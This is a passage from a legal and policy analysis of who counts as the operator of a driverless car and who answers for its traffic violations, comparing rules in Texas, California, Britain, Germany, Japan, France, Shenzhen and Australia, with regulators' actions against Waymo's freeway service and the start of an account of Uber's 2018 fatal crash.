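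No state appears to have adopted the Act. In 2020 Washington's legislators considered a bill, HB 2470, based on the idea of an automated-driving provider. The Washington State Autonomous Vehicle Work Group commented that the general framework was good but lacked details important to safety, and that there was no urgent need to regulate deployment.

### How Texas changed its answer

Texas has used two definitions of the operator. Its 2017 law treated the owner of the automated driving system as the operator, even if the owner was not in the car, but "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance" with traffic and vehicle laws. The law also considered the system itself to be licensed to drive.

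The weakness was the word "owner". The legislature borrowed its definition from the vehicle registration chapter, which deals with who owns a car, but the law defined the system as hardware and software together. A family that buys a self-driving car owns the car and its computers, while the developer may keep ownership of the software and only license it to them. Either might therefore have been the owner of the system.

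The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, which took effect in September 2025, replaced this rule. When an automated driving system is engaged, "the automated driving system is the operator of the vehicle". Under a separate subsection, any traffic citation goes to the vehicle's owner, or to the authorisation holder if the vehicle runs under a state authorisation. Businesses that carry passengers or goods without a human driver have needed an authorisation since 28 May 2026.

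It is fairly clear that the software was the operator of the taxi that ran the red light, and that the authorisation holder gets the ticket. That company need not have written the software. It can support its application with the manufacturer's statement that the vehicle can obey traffic law, so a taxi firm may receive tickets for faults in code it has never seen.

Nobody seems to have explained publicly why the definition changed. The sponsor's statement of intent in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) covers only lorry firms' fear that putting safety equipment in lorries might turn their independent drivers into employees. The change could matter outside traffic enforcement. The 2017 law made the owner the operator "solely" for judging compliance with traffic and vehicle laws, whereas the system is now the operator for purposes "including" that one. An owner sued for damages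 might argue that the system, not the owner, was operating the car.

The new wording also leaves a gap for Level 3 cars. The statute makes the software the operator of any motor vehicle on which an automated driving system is engaged, including a Level 3 system. But the subsection on citations covers only an "automated motor vehicle", defined as one capable of Level 4 or 5. If a Level 3 car speeds while its system is engaged, these provisions do not direct the ticket to anyone. An officer would probably ticket the human in the driver's seat, who could argue that she was not operating the car.

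The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026) gives police another definition of the operator, "the entity or person who causes the Automated Driving System to engage". This wording resembles California's and does not appear in the Texas statute's rules on automated driving.

The statute uses "operate" in two senses, which helps explain the department's definition. The software operates the vehicle by driving it. But the statute also forbids "a person" to operate automated vehicles commercially without authorisation, and there the word means running the business. TxDMV's web page *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* uses both senses in one sentence, describing vehicles "operated by an engaged automated driving system" and requiring "the operator" to hold an authorisation. Software cannot apply for an authorisation, so the second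 operator must be a human or a company.

The police handout describes the business operator reasonably well, but an officer could misread it as a rule about who gets the ticket. Texas lets a ride-hailing company use automated vehicles that another firm operates under contract. If the ride-hailing company's app sets the car in motion, an officer relying on the handout could ticket that company, but under the statute the ticket goes to whoever holds the authorisation.

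The handout for officers also says that the bill's requirements and enforcement processes do not apply to personal use. That is true of the authorisation requirement, but the rule that tickets go to the vehicle's owner covers private Level 4 cars too.

Private cars show the differences between state rules more clearly than taxis do. Suppose the owner of a Level 4 car starts the system, gets in the back and falls asleep, and the car then runs a red light.

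| Rule | Operator of the driverless taxi | Operator of the private car |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably the taxi firm | The sleeping owner, who started the system |
| Florida | The system | The system |
| Uniform Act | Whichever company declared itself the provider | The provider, probably the carmaker |
| Texas, 2017 law | The owner of the driving system | The owner of the driving system, who may or may not be the sleeper |
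| Texas, current law | The system, with the ticket going to the authorisation holder | The system, with the ticket going to the sleeping owner |

California and Texas can both hold the sleeping owner responsible for the violation, although the owner could neither see the light nor change the software. The owner did choose to use the car and is easy for the police to find. But fining the owner gives the developer little direct reason to correct the fault.

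### Duties given to a thing

Calling software the "operator" gives it one role in one part of the law but does not make it a legal person. Texas defines an automated driving system as "hardware and software" and issues tickets for its violations to someone else, which would be unnecessary if the system could pay them. Under the same bill, a "driver" in the state's ride-hailing rules includes an automated vehicle. If such labels created legal persons, both a driverless taxi and its driving system would be legal persons in Texas.

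Calling the software the driver can still be useful. It lets a court apply the rule about red lights without any change to the traffic code, and it makes clear that a passenger does not need a driving licence. It causes problems when a legislature gives the software a duty without naming a person or company to carry it out.

Texas law requires the people involved in a collision to stop, give their details and help anyone who is hurt. For a crash involving an automated vehicle, the statute gives these duties to the vehicle itself, any human driver, or "a person on behalf of" the vehicle. The car can stop and perhaps transmit its registration details, but it cannot help a cyclist with a broken leg. A person acting for the car could call an ambulance, but the section does not say whether that person should come from the taxi firm, the developer, a contractor or somewhere else. If nobody calls,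 a court cannot punish the car, and each of these parties can argue that the duty belonged to another.

The statute resolves some other mismatches by dropping the duty. A ride-hailing rule that by its nature applies only to a human driver does not apply to a vehicle while its automated system is engaged. Dropping a rule about a driver's eyesight would do no harm, but other rules may provide protection that passengers still need.

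The Uniform Act also contains a duty with no assigned holder. An automated vehicle "must be properly maintained", but the drafters acknowledge that they did not say by whom. They expected the state to enforce the rule partly against the vehicle, by refusing to register it or by impounding it. This works for maintenance because impounding a car keeps it from endangering anyone, much as arresting a ship keeps it in port. It would not work for a duty to help an injured person, because impounding the car does not help her.

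### Companies that drive through machines and people

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, helped draft the Uniform Act as its reporter. In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, his evidence to the US Senate Commerce Committee on 4 February 2026, he rejected the words "self-driving" and "driverless". He argued that the vehicles already have drivers, namely "the companies developing and deploying them", which act through a combination of "machine agents" and "human agents" (Smith, 2026).

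Three weeks later, Smith (2026) explained what he meant in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*. The machine agents include what engineers call the automated driving system, and the human agents include the remote assistants who communicate with vehicles, passengers and emergency crews. Of the two, only the assistants can be agents in the legal sense, but Smith's argument does not depend on this difference because he treats what either does as the company's driving.

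His approach simplifies the taxi case if one company wrote the software, runs the cars and employs the assistants. That company would be the driver that ran the red light, whether the software misread the signal or the assistant's guidance confused it. The cause might still matter to a claim for damages.

Treating the company as the driver would also preserve some duties that a self-driving system cannot perform. Smith points out that professional drivers often do more than drive, for example by securing a passenger's wheelchair. Automating the driving does not automate that help, and without regulation it may stop. If the company is the driver, a legislature can leave the duty in place and let the company decide whether to meet it by building a device or sending a person.

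The approach is harder to apply when several companies divide the work. In the cyclist's case, three firms do, and the remote assistant might work for a fourth. "Developing and deploying" describes at least two of them. A court can divide compensation among several companies, but a traffic code written for one driver per car does not specify how two companies share a ticket or which company's permission to drive the state should suspend.

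Smith has raised a similar problem with the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the US House of Representatives. The bill would place most of its duties on the "manufacturers" of automated driving systems and vehicles, and he asked the senators which companies that term would include. If it is read narrowly, a vehicle might reach the road without any company that counts as its manufacturer. Because the bill also limits state power, a broad reading might stop states from regulating many other firms in the industry.

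The Uniform Act's declaration solves much of this, because one company names itself as the provider before the car goes on the road. But the companies choose which one, and the drafters expressly allow an affiliated firm. A developer could choose a subsidiary that meets one of the technical qualifications but has few assets. The provider must state that it can meet its responsibilities, and the state may investigate, but the Act sets no minimum capital. The vehicle must carry the usual insurance, which may be too little for a serious injury.

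Smith told the senators that vehicles stay on the road for decades and can outlast the companies that made them. Under the Uniform Act, a car loses its designation when its provider dissolves, and the state may then suspend the car's registration. The owner could get a temporary registration to drive it by hand. A car built without a steering wheel, like the one Google described to NHTSA, could not lawfully operate on public roads unless another provider agreed to become its driver.

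## Naming the responsible party in advance in Britain, Germany, Japan and other countries

The American Uniform Act relies heavily on a company's own declaration that it is fit to be the driver. Other countries also identify a responsible party before a driverless vehicle goes on the road, and several give a public authority more say in the choice. They differ on whether this party should be the maker, the owner or the firm that runs the service.

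Britain's scheme came from a four-year review by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, which proposed three new legal roles. The first is a company responsible for how the vehicle drives. The second is a company, possibly the same one, that oversees journeys on which no one in the vehicle is responsible for it. The third is the person in the driving seat while the car drives itself. Parliament adopted all three roles in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, though most of the Act is not yet in force.

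### The self-driving test

The government may authorise a vehicle only if it passes the Act's self-driving test. The test requires a vehicle that is designed or adapted to travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls its motion and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention".

The monitoring condition excludes Level 2 driver assistance, because the human must watch the road. It would also exclude a taxi that depends on a remote employee watching a video feed, ready to brake. The remote assistant who advised the taxi about the roadworks would not make it fail the condition, because she gave guidance and was not standing by to stop the car. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on the detailed rules, likewise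 says that such assistants' work should not be safety-critical and that the system should keep final responsibility for the driving.

A car drives "safely" if it drives to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" if its risk of breaking traffic law is acceptably low. Officials must judge both for particular places and conditions, so the same car might pass on motorways but fail in city centres.

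The transport secretary must publish a statement of safety principles to guide these judgments. The principles must be designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads safer than they would otherwise be. Nobody can authorise a vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement.

The government published a draft in June 2026 with its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). It proposed the lowest standard the Act allows, equivalence with a careful and competent driver. It argued that such a driver is already better than average, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Nobody has defined a higher standard, and a draft United Nations regulation uses much the same one, so a stricter British rule could delay the technology and postpone any saving of lives it might bring. Some respondents to an earlier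 call for evidence thought the standard too low, given what the machines can do.

The draft describes good driving through ten principles, such as anticipating hazards and interacting safely with cyclists and pedestrians. The government decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because British trials will be too small to show whether a vehicle has met one. That reason is sound for the first few years, but without a target, "acceptably safe" will depend heavily on officials' judgment. Foreign data is of limited help. The consultation cites research by Waymo, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States, but the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) says such results may not carry over to London's more complex roads.

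### Authorising a vehicle and its features

The transport secretary may authorise a single vehicle or a whole type, though in practice the Vehicle Certification Agency will do this. An authorisation identifies each self-driving feature, how it switches on and off, and where and when it may drive. It also classes each feature as "user-in-charge", which needs a responsible person on board, or "no-user-in-charge", which doesn't.

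One car could have both kinds of feature. It might need a responsible person on the motorway but park itself with nobody inside. The authorisation must make it possible to tell which feature was on at any moment, because different people are responsible for each.

A public register will list the company responsible for each authorised vehicle. An authorisation takes effect only once it is in the register, so the injured cyclist could look up which company was responsible for the taxi's driving.

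### The self-driving entity and the journey's overseer

That company is the authorised self-driving entity. The Act requires one for each authorised vehicle at all times and gives it general responsibility for making sure the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test. It doesn't have to be the carmaker or the software developer. It could be an individual, though few could do the job.

The entity must be of good repute and good financial standing, and competent to carry out its duties. The Act leaves the details to regulations. To assess repute, the Department for Transport suggests looking at criminal convictions, references and any disciplinary action by a professional body. To show competence, a company might submit a safety management system that sets out who is responsible for what.

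The financial test is the most relevant to the problem of judgment-proof companies. The department wants each entity to have enough money to update the software for the vehicle's whole life, comply with the regulator's demands and pay any penalties or redress. But it would adjust the requirement to the size of the fleet, and suggests a company might rely on an overdraft or insurance instead of cash. An overdraft is weak security, because a bank can usually withdraw it when a company gets into trouble, which is when the regulator would need the money. The British test is still stricter than the Uniform Act.

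If an entity collapses and nobody replaces it, the vehicle no longer meets the terms of its authorisation, and the regulator can withdraw that authorisation. The owner of a car without a steering wheel would then be no better off than under the Uniform Act.

Journeys with no user-in-charge also need a licensed no-user-in-charge operator, which must meet similar tests of repute, finance and competence. The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey, such as a breakdown, a badly loaded vehicle, a passenger who falls ill or a police officer who needs to speak to someone. It might send out a support vehicle or have remote staff assist the driving system. It could hire contractors for maintenance or remote operations, but it would remain legally responsible for overseeing the journey.

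In the taxi case, the software developer would probably be the self-driving entity and the taxi firm the licensed operator. One company could be both, and the department has promised an integrated scheme for such companies. With a privately owned car, the department expects the operator to handle some matters, such as breakdowns, while the owner may have to insure the car and keep it roadworthy.

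It is an offence to use a vehicle with nobody in a position to control it unless it has an authorised feature and a licensed operator. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, rising to five if the vehicle seriously injures someone and life if it kills someone. The accused has a defence if they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that the vehicle lacked a driver or the required authorisation and oversight.

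### The person in the driving seat

If a feature needs a responsible person, that person is the driver until she switches it on. She then becomes the user-in-charge, someone who is in the vehicle and able to take control but is not controlling it. She is not criminally liable for how the car drives, including whether it speeds, runs a red light or uses its signals and lights correctly.

For most other purposes she is still the driver. She must have a licence, stay awake and in the driving seat, and be under the limits for alcohol and drugs. The Department for Transport says she will be able to use the car's built-in screen, which will switch off when she has to take over driving, but not a mobile phone. She also remains responsible for tolls and for where the car is standing if she chooses to leave it. She commits a new offence if she switches on the system when any careful user would see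 that the car is in a dangerous state.

She loses her immunity if she deliberately interfered with the car so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to. In a criminal case, she must also prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time. To do so, she may need the car's records of when the system was on, which the manufacturer or the self-driving entity may hold.

When the system needs a human to take over, it issues a "transition demand". The person must be able to notice the demand, even if she has a disability, and must have enough time to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving itself safely and legally until that time runs out. It must then alert her again and, if she still does not respond, deal safely with the situation.

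The Act does not specify how many seconds the driver must be given to take over. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least ten, while the draft regulation on self-driving systems lets the manufacturer choose the period but requires it to justify the choice. A longer period is safer for someone absorbed in a film, but it requires the car to predict problems earlier.

Once the period ends, the user-in-charge is responsible for the driving even if she has not touched the wheel, except where the offence results from the car's failure to cope safely with her lack of response. The Act also protects her if she takes over and faces a situation that the system created. For example, if the car hands back control so close to a red light that no careful driver could stop, she is not guilty of running it.

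### Sanctions, and offences of misleading the regulator

Under the Act, a vehicle "commits a traffic infraction" if, while driving itself, it does something that would be an offence if a person were in control. Officials must assume that nothing can be proved about that hypothetical person's state of mind, so they do not have to ask what the software knew or intended. The self-driving entity faces the consequences, although the wording makes the vehicle sound like the offender.

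The regulator can send the entity a compliance notice, which requires it to make similar infractions less likely, for instance by correcting the software. A redress notice requires it to put right or compensate for loss, damage or annoyance to other road users. A monetary penalty notice imposes a fine, and regulations may link the maximum to the company's turnover. The regulator can also restrict, suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation, and may suspend it on suspicion while it investigates. Licensed operators can receive the same three notices, and regulations may allow the government to suspend or withdraw their licences.

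The regulator can use any of these powers against the entity after a single infraction. The self-driving test is less strict because it accepts a low risk of infractions. A company whose car passed the test could therefore face a penalty the first time the car ran a red light, depending on how the regulator uses its discretion.

The regulator cannot issue any of the three notices to the entity for an infraction caused entirely by the licensed operator's failure to meet its own licensing requirements. If the remote assistant's bad guidance alone sent the taxi through the red light, and that guidance breached the operator's requirements, the regulator would pursue the taxi firm. If the software also misread the signal, the regulator could still pursue the developer.

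The entity does not commit a crime when the car runs the red light. The Act's criminal offences for companies mainly cover dishonesty and secrecy about safety, because the regulator depends on what companies disclose.

| Conduct | Who may be guilty | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to comply with the regulator's demand for information or an interview, or answering falsely | The company and, in some cases, the individual called to answer | 2 years |
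| Giving false or misleading safety information, or failing to provide it when required | The company, including one still applying for approval | 5 years |
| Destroying, hiding or altering safety information to keep the truth from the regulator | Anyone | 5 years |
| Either of the two offences above, if the truth would have revealed a greater risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone | Whoever committed the earlier offence | 14 years |

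The prison sentences matter only because individuals can be guilty too. Regulations may require a company to nominate a consenting individual to be responsible for information it gives the government. If the company breaks the rules on that information, the nominated person is also guilty unless she proves she took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers are guilty if they consented to the offence or knowingly went along with it. On the Act's wording, anyone convicted of the five-year offence in one of these ways could apparently face the 14-year offence as well if someone was hurt.

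Companies also have a defence if they took all reasonable precautions. But for the basic offences, prosecutors do not have to prove that a company knew its information was false, which avoids the difficulty in the Law Commission's example of the AI that misled investors.

### What applies in December 2026

As of June 2026, ministers had yet to bring into force the provisions on authorisation, self-driving entities, licensed operators and users-in-charge, and the safety principles those provisions depend on were still in draft. The government planned another consultation for the second half of 2026, according to Business Car. In *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects the whole scheme to be operating in the second half of 2027.

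Some smaller parts of the Automated Vehicles Act are already in force. Since January 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered self-driving equipment and its software (Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*). Marketing restrictions are due to start on 7 January 2027, including a ban on communications likely to make people think an ordinary car can drive itself (Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*).

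Under the most significant part now in force, the government has been able to grant permits for automated taxis and buses since 15 May 2026, including for trials without a driver. A permit specifies the area, the vehicles and the conditions, and it exempts the service from ordinary taxi and bus licensing. For a service like a taxi, the local licensing authority must agree, but the law treats it as having agreed if it does not reply within six weeks or refuses without giving written reasons. In London that authority is Transport for London (TfL), and the London Assembly Transport Committee wants TfL to have the power to grant the permits itself.

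Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, using cars that Transport for London had licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles rather than under one of these permits. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that a licensed driver must therefore sit behind the wheel, ready to intervene, and is legally responsible throughout the journey. At the time, no operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London. In October the committee reported that fully autonomous passenger services had not yet launched anywhere in Europe.

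The full scheme will make a company responsible for how the car drives, but a permit makes its holder responsible only for meeting the permit's conditions. A driverless trial that starts before late 2027 would therefore carry passengers without an authorised self-driving entity, the company on which the rest of the Act depends. Regulations can allow the government to suspend or withdraw a permit, but the civil penalties for breaching one were not in force by June.

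### Germany's keeper and technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in July 2021 to cover vehicles without a driver. A 2017 amendment covers cars that still need one. Under that amendment, the person who switches on the system remains the driver even though she is not steering. She may turn her attention away from the road but must be ready to take over.

For vehicles without a driver, the Act requires the manufacturer to assess the risks, protect the vehicle against hacking and formally declare that it meets the law's technical requirements, which include being able to obey traffic rules by itself. The federal vehicle authority then decides whether to grant an operating permit, and a separate authority approves the area where the vehicle may run.

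The second party is the keeper, a long-standing role in German traffic law. The keeper is whoever controls the vehicle and uses it for their own purposes. This is usually the owner, and it can be a company. The keeper must maintain the self-driving equipment regularly, ensure that someone carries out the technical supervision, and compensate people the vehicle injures.

The technical supervisor must be a human. She doesn't drive the vehicle, but must be able to switch off its self-driving function and approve manoeuvres it proposes. If a lorry blocks the lane, for example, the vehicle might propose crossing a solid line, and she would use the data it sends to decide whether that was safe. If the vehicle stops itself because of a problem, she must contact the passengers and take whatever steps road safety requires.

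In Britain, the duties of the remote assistant in the taxi case would therefore come mainly from her employer, which holds the licence, while the German statute would impose duties on her directly if she were the technical supervisor.

Requiring a human means somebody can stop the vehicle and talk to the people inside. It also risks blaming a control-room worker for a decision she had a few seconds to make, using information the software selected. The keeper's duty to ensure proper supervision reduces that risk, because a keeper that gave her too many vehicles to supervise or poor equipment would have breached that duty.

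German law does not name anyone as the driver of such a vehicle. If a software fault makes the taxi run a red light, the keeper may have maintained it perfectly and the supervisor may never have had a decision to make. The authorities can reconsider the vehicle's permit, but no party takes the driver's place, whereas in Britain the authorised self-driving entity will.

### Japan's permit holder

Japan's amended Road Traffic Act has allowed Level 4 driverless services since April 2023. An organisation that wants to run one submits a plan for approval to the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police. The commission consults the local mayor before deciding. The conditions for approval include benefit to local residents as well as safety.

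The permit holder must follow its plan and appoint a human supervisor, who may be on board or in a control room. The commission can suspend or revoke the permit if the holder breaks the rules. A carmaker could apply for a permit, but so could a bus company or local transport firm that had no part in developing the software.

The Japanese statute does not count this kind of operation as "driving". On its own, that would remove all the duties traffic law places on drivers, including the duty to help after a crash, so the statute assigns replacement duties to people. A remote supervisor must alert the fire service, which runs Japan's ambulances, and send staff to the scene. If the taxi hit the cyclist in Japan, it would be clear who had to get help for her, unlike in Texas.

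The approach suits a bus service on a fixed route, with one organisation in charge of the vehicles and staff. It is less suited to a private car that drives itself wherever its owner wants to go, since few families could submit an operating plan and staff a control room.

### France, Shenzhen and Australia's plans

France changed its Highway Code through an ordinance of April 2021, which took full effect in September 2022. While an automated system controls a car within its conditions of use, the driver is not criminally responsible for the car's manoeuvres. If the car kills or injures someone during that time, the manufacturer or its authorised representative can instead be guilty of unintentionally causing the death or injury. The driver must remain able to respond to a request to take over.

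In France, a prosecutor must prove that the manufacturer was at fault. If the carmaker had tested its system thoroughly and could not have known about a defect, it might not be guilty even if its car ran a red light and hurt someone. The British regulator could penalise a self-driving entity for the same infraction without showing fault, but a penalty notice carries less stigma than a conviction for injuring someone.

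France has separate rules for automated transport systems, such as shuttles that run on set routes or within set zones. The designer of the system, the organiser of the service and the operator each have their own safety duties. A qualified human must carry out any remote intervention. A driverless taxi service would be closer to these systems than to a private car with a driver.

The Chinese city of Shenzhen has had its own regulations since August 2022. If a car has a human driver, the police hold that driver responsible even when an automated system was on. If a fully automated car has no driver, they hold its owner or manager responsible, but without the penalty points a human driver would get. The owner or manager also compensates injured people when the car is at fault, and may recover the money from the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash.

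This rule is simple for the police and the injured person because a car's owner is usually easy to trace. But, as in Texas, fining an owner who cannot repair the software puts little direct pressure on its developer.

Australia plans to put most of the responsibility on an "automated driving system entity". Under policy that its National Transport Commission set out in 2022, a company would nominate itself for this role, certify that its system was safe and be responsible for the system throughout its life. The company would need a presence in Australia, adequate finances and insurance. Its executives would have a personal duty to take care that the company met its obligations. A national regulator would oversee the company once the vehicles were on the road.

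The Australian entity resembles the British self-driving entity, but its executives would face a broader duty. The British Act's provisions on senior managers concern safety information and cooperation with the regulator. An Australian executive could breach the duty by neglecting safety, even if the company had told the regulator everything.

### One taxi under six sets of rules

| Place | Who answers for how the system drives | Who handles maintenance and oversight | Who must be a human being |
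|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (expected from late 2027) | The authorised self-driving entity | The entity keeps the system up to standard; the licensed operator oversees journeys with no user-in-charge | The user-in-charge, if the feature needs one |
| Germany (vehicles without a driver) | No one takes the driver's place; the manufacturer declares that the vehicle can obey traffic rules | The keeper, with the technical supervisor | The technical supervisor |
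| Japan (Level 4 services) | The permit holder, through its permit | The permit holder | The supervisor, on board or remote |
| France | The manufacturer, for deaths and injuries caused by its fault | The operator and others, in automated transport systems | The driver of a private car; anyone who intervenes remotely in a transport system |
| Shenzhen | The owner or manager if there is no driver; otherwise the driver | Mainly the owner or manager | The driver, unless the car is fully automated |
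| Australia (planned) | The automated driving system entity | The same entity, for the driving system | A person ready to take over, if the system needs one |

"The operating company" therefore covers several roles. In the taxi case, Britain would probably hold the developer responsible for the red light and the taxi firm responsible for overseeing the journey. In Shenzhen, the police would go to the taxi firm as the car's owner. In Japan, the taxi firm would probably hold the permit, while in Germany it would be the keeper and would have to find a human supervisor. For a private car, a French prosecutor would pursue the carmaker, but only if the carmaker had been at fault.

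Each choice of responsible party has a practical advantage. The maker or developer can correct a fault in every vehicle at once. The fleet operator can keep a car off the road in bad weather and send someone to help after a crash. The keeper is easy to identify and can make sure the brakes and sensors work. A country that names only one of them has to rely on contracts or other laws to influence the others.

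These differences matter little when one company develops the software and also owns and runs the fleet, since it would hold nearly every role. They become important when the company sells its cars to other taxi firms or to families. The company may still control the software, but in some countries most of the legal duties will have passed to the buyer, who cannot change it.

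## Tickets, permits and prosecutions when a driverless car breaks the law

California sends a driverless car's traffic violations to the manufacturer of its self-driving technology, which can usually change the software. Until July 2026 the police had no way to do this. In September 2025 officers in San Bruno watched a Waymo taxi make an illegal U-turn and had nobody to ticket. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), explains in the Los Angeles Times' *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that an ordinary citation has to go to a licensed person and counts against that person's licence.

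Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 statute, created a substitute called a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance. It could not take effect until the DMV issued regulations, which it did in April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators, gives the notices' start date as 1 January, but the DMV's instructions to manufacturers give 1 July.

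### From the roadside to the permit

Suppose an officer in California sees the taxi run the red light. She writes down the alleged violation, the time and place, the number plate, and that the car was driving itself. According to the law firm Covington, the new regulations require a visible indicator that the system is on, which helps her tell from outside the car.

The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains how an officer delivers a notice. The officer may tell the remote operator that a notice is coming. The officer then leaves it in the car with the registration and insurance papers or hands it to the person the company sends to the scene. If the officer did not stop the car, the notice goes to the manufacturer's address.

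The manufacturer has 72 hours after receiving the notice to pass it to the DMV. If the officer reasonably believed that the driving put someone at risk of injury, she can ask for a priority review, and the manufacturer then has only 24 hours. A manufacturer that misses either deadline can lose its permit, even if the violation was minor.

The DMV reviews the incident and can request video and data on the car's speed, braking and steering. It then decides what the manufacturer must correct. If the manufacturer can't correct the problem, or the violations continue, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke the manufacturer's permit. Under Vehicle Code section 38752, the part of AB 1777 that covers notices, the manufacturer can dispute the violation, and a notice does not create a presumption that the vehicle is unsafe.

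California's Vehicle Code uses "manufacturer" for the company that builds a car with self-driving technology or installs the technology later. This company may not be the car's "operator". If a developer installed its system in a taxi firm's cars, the developer would get the notice of a violation, though the taxi firm would probably count as the operator. The difference has had little effect on Waymo, which is both manufacturer and operator.

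### Why a notice is not a fine

Section 38752 sets no fine. The licensing authority learns of a possible fault from the notice and decides whether to act on it. Groveman explains that the manufacturer is "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior".

Parking tickets, which the police could already issue to driverless cars, suggest that an ordinary fine would matter little. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars received 4,178 tickets in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, for nearly $1 million in fines. By September 2025 Waymo was making over a million passenger trips a month in California, so the fines come to roughly five cents a trip. The company says it is learning from its cars' mistakes. The number of tickets has kept rising, though Waymo is also making more trips.

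One weakness of a system without fines is that a company may face no consequence for an isolated violation unless the DMV chooses to act, while a human driver pays a fine every time the police catch her running a red light. California has since added a financial penalty for one kind of conduct, blocking emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders*).

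In Texas, the company that holds the state authorisation receives an ordinary traffic citation, with a fine. The state can also suspend the authorisation, so the main difference from California is the fine for each violation. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026) shows that tickets can also reveal behaviour the software repeats. A single update might stop that behaviour, whereas a city would have to deter 64 human drivers separately.

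The California DMV requires manufacturers to report the new notices that police issue, but no count appears to be public. It is therefore too early to tell whether the notices lead to corrections or are mostly filed without further action.

### Waymo's removal from California's freeways

The DMV can act against a permit without a notice. Its most important recent order came after Waymo's taxis repeatedly drove into closed lanes.

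On 18 May 2026, Waymo taxis entered active construction zones on Bay Area freeways. The company suspended its freeway service and recalled its cars to update the software. At the end of July, it was about to return to the freeways (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). The update did not solve the problem. Recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

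Two events in that period led to the order. On 5 November, three taxis drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a taxi tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

The California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the restrictions took effect on Wednesday 11 November. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the order to the same day. Some accounts seem to date it to Tuesday 17 November, when the DMV announced it.

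The DMV's legal ground was that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard to public safety", because of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* adds that restrictions and corrective actions imposed after the incidents in May had not prevented the new ones. The regulations let the DMV act against a permit if it finds either an imminent hazard or an "unreasonable risk" of harm. Covington points out that they do not define "unreasonable risk". The DMV did not have to wait for someone to be hurt or show that anyone at Waymo had been careless.

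Under its 2018 regulations, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's whole permit, and the Assembly's paper counts just two companies against which it had done so. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced powers to limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather it may drive. The DMV can also limit a fleet's hours or require a human test driver on board. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV has restricted Waymo's permits for driverless testing and commercial service, keeping its taxis off freeways but not city streets.

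Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no collisions or injuries, and that it was working with officials to resume freeway driving. It also stopped using freeways elsewhere in the country. It had previously used them in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

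By 30 November Waymo had issued two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for taxis that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand, a fault that a software update had already fixed. The other was for the closed freeway lanes, and Waymo's only remedy so far was to keep the cars off freeways. The DMV will lift its order when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, but there was no sign of that by the end of November.

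The order applied to every driverless Waymo in California on the same day. Local emergency officials now have a narrower version of this power. They can tell a company to clear an area, and the company must direct its whole fleet to leave within two minutes.

The power to suspend a whole service can also do harm. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and if that is right, a suspension would push passengers into more dangerous cars. A ban limited to freeways would do less of this harm. But an average over all of Waymo's driving is weak evidence of the danger to a road worker standing in a closed lane.

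### Uber's fatal crash in Arizona

Prosecutors charged the safety driver, but not the company, over the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

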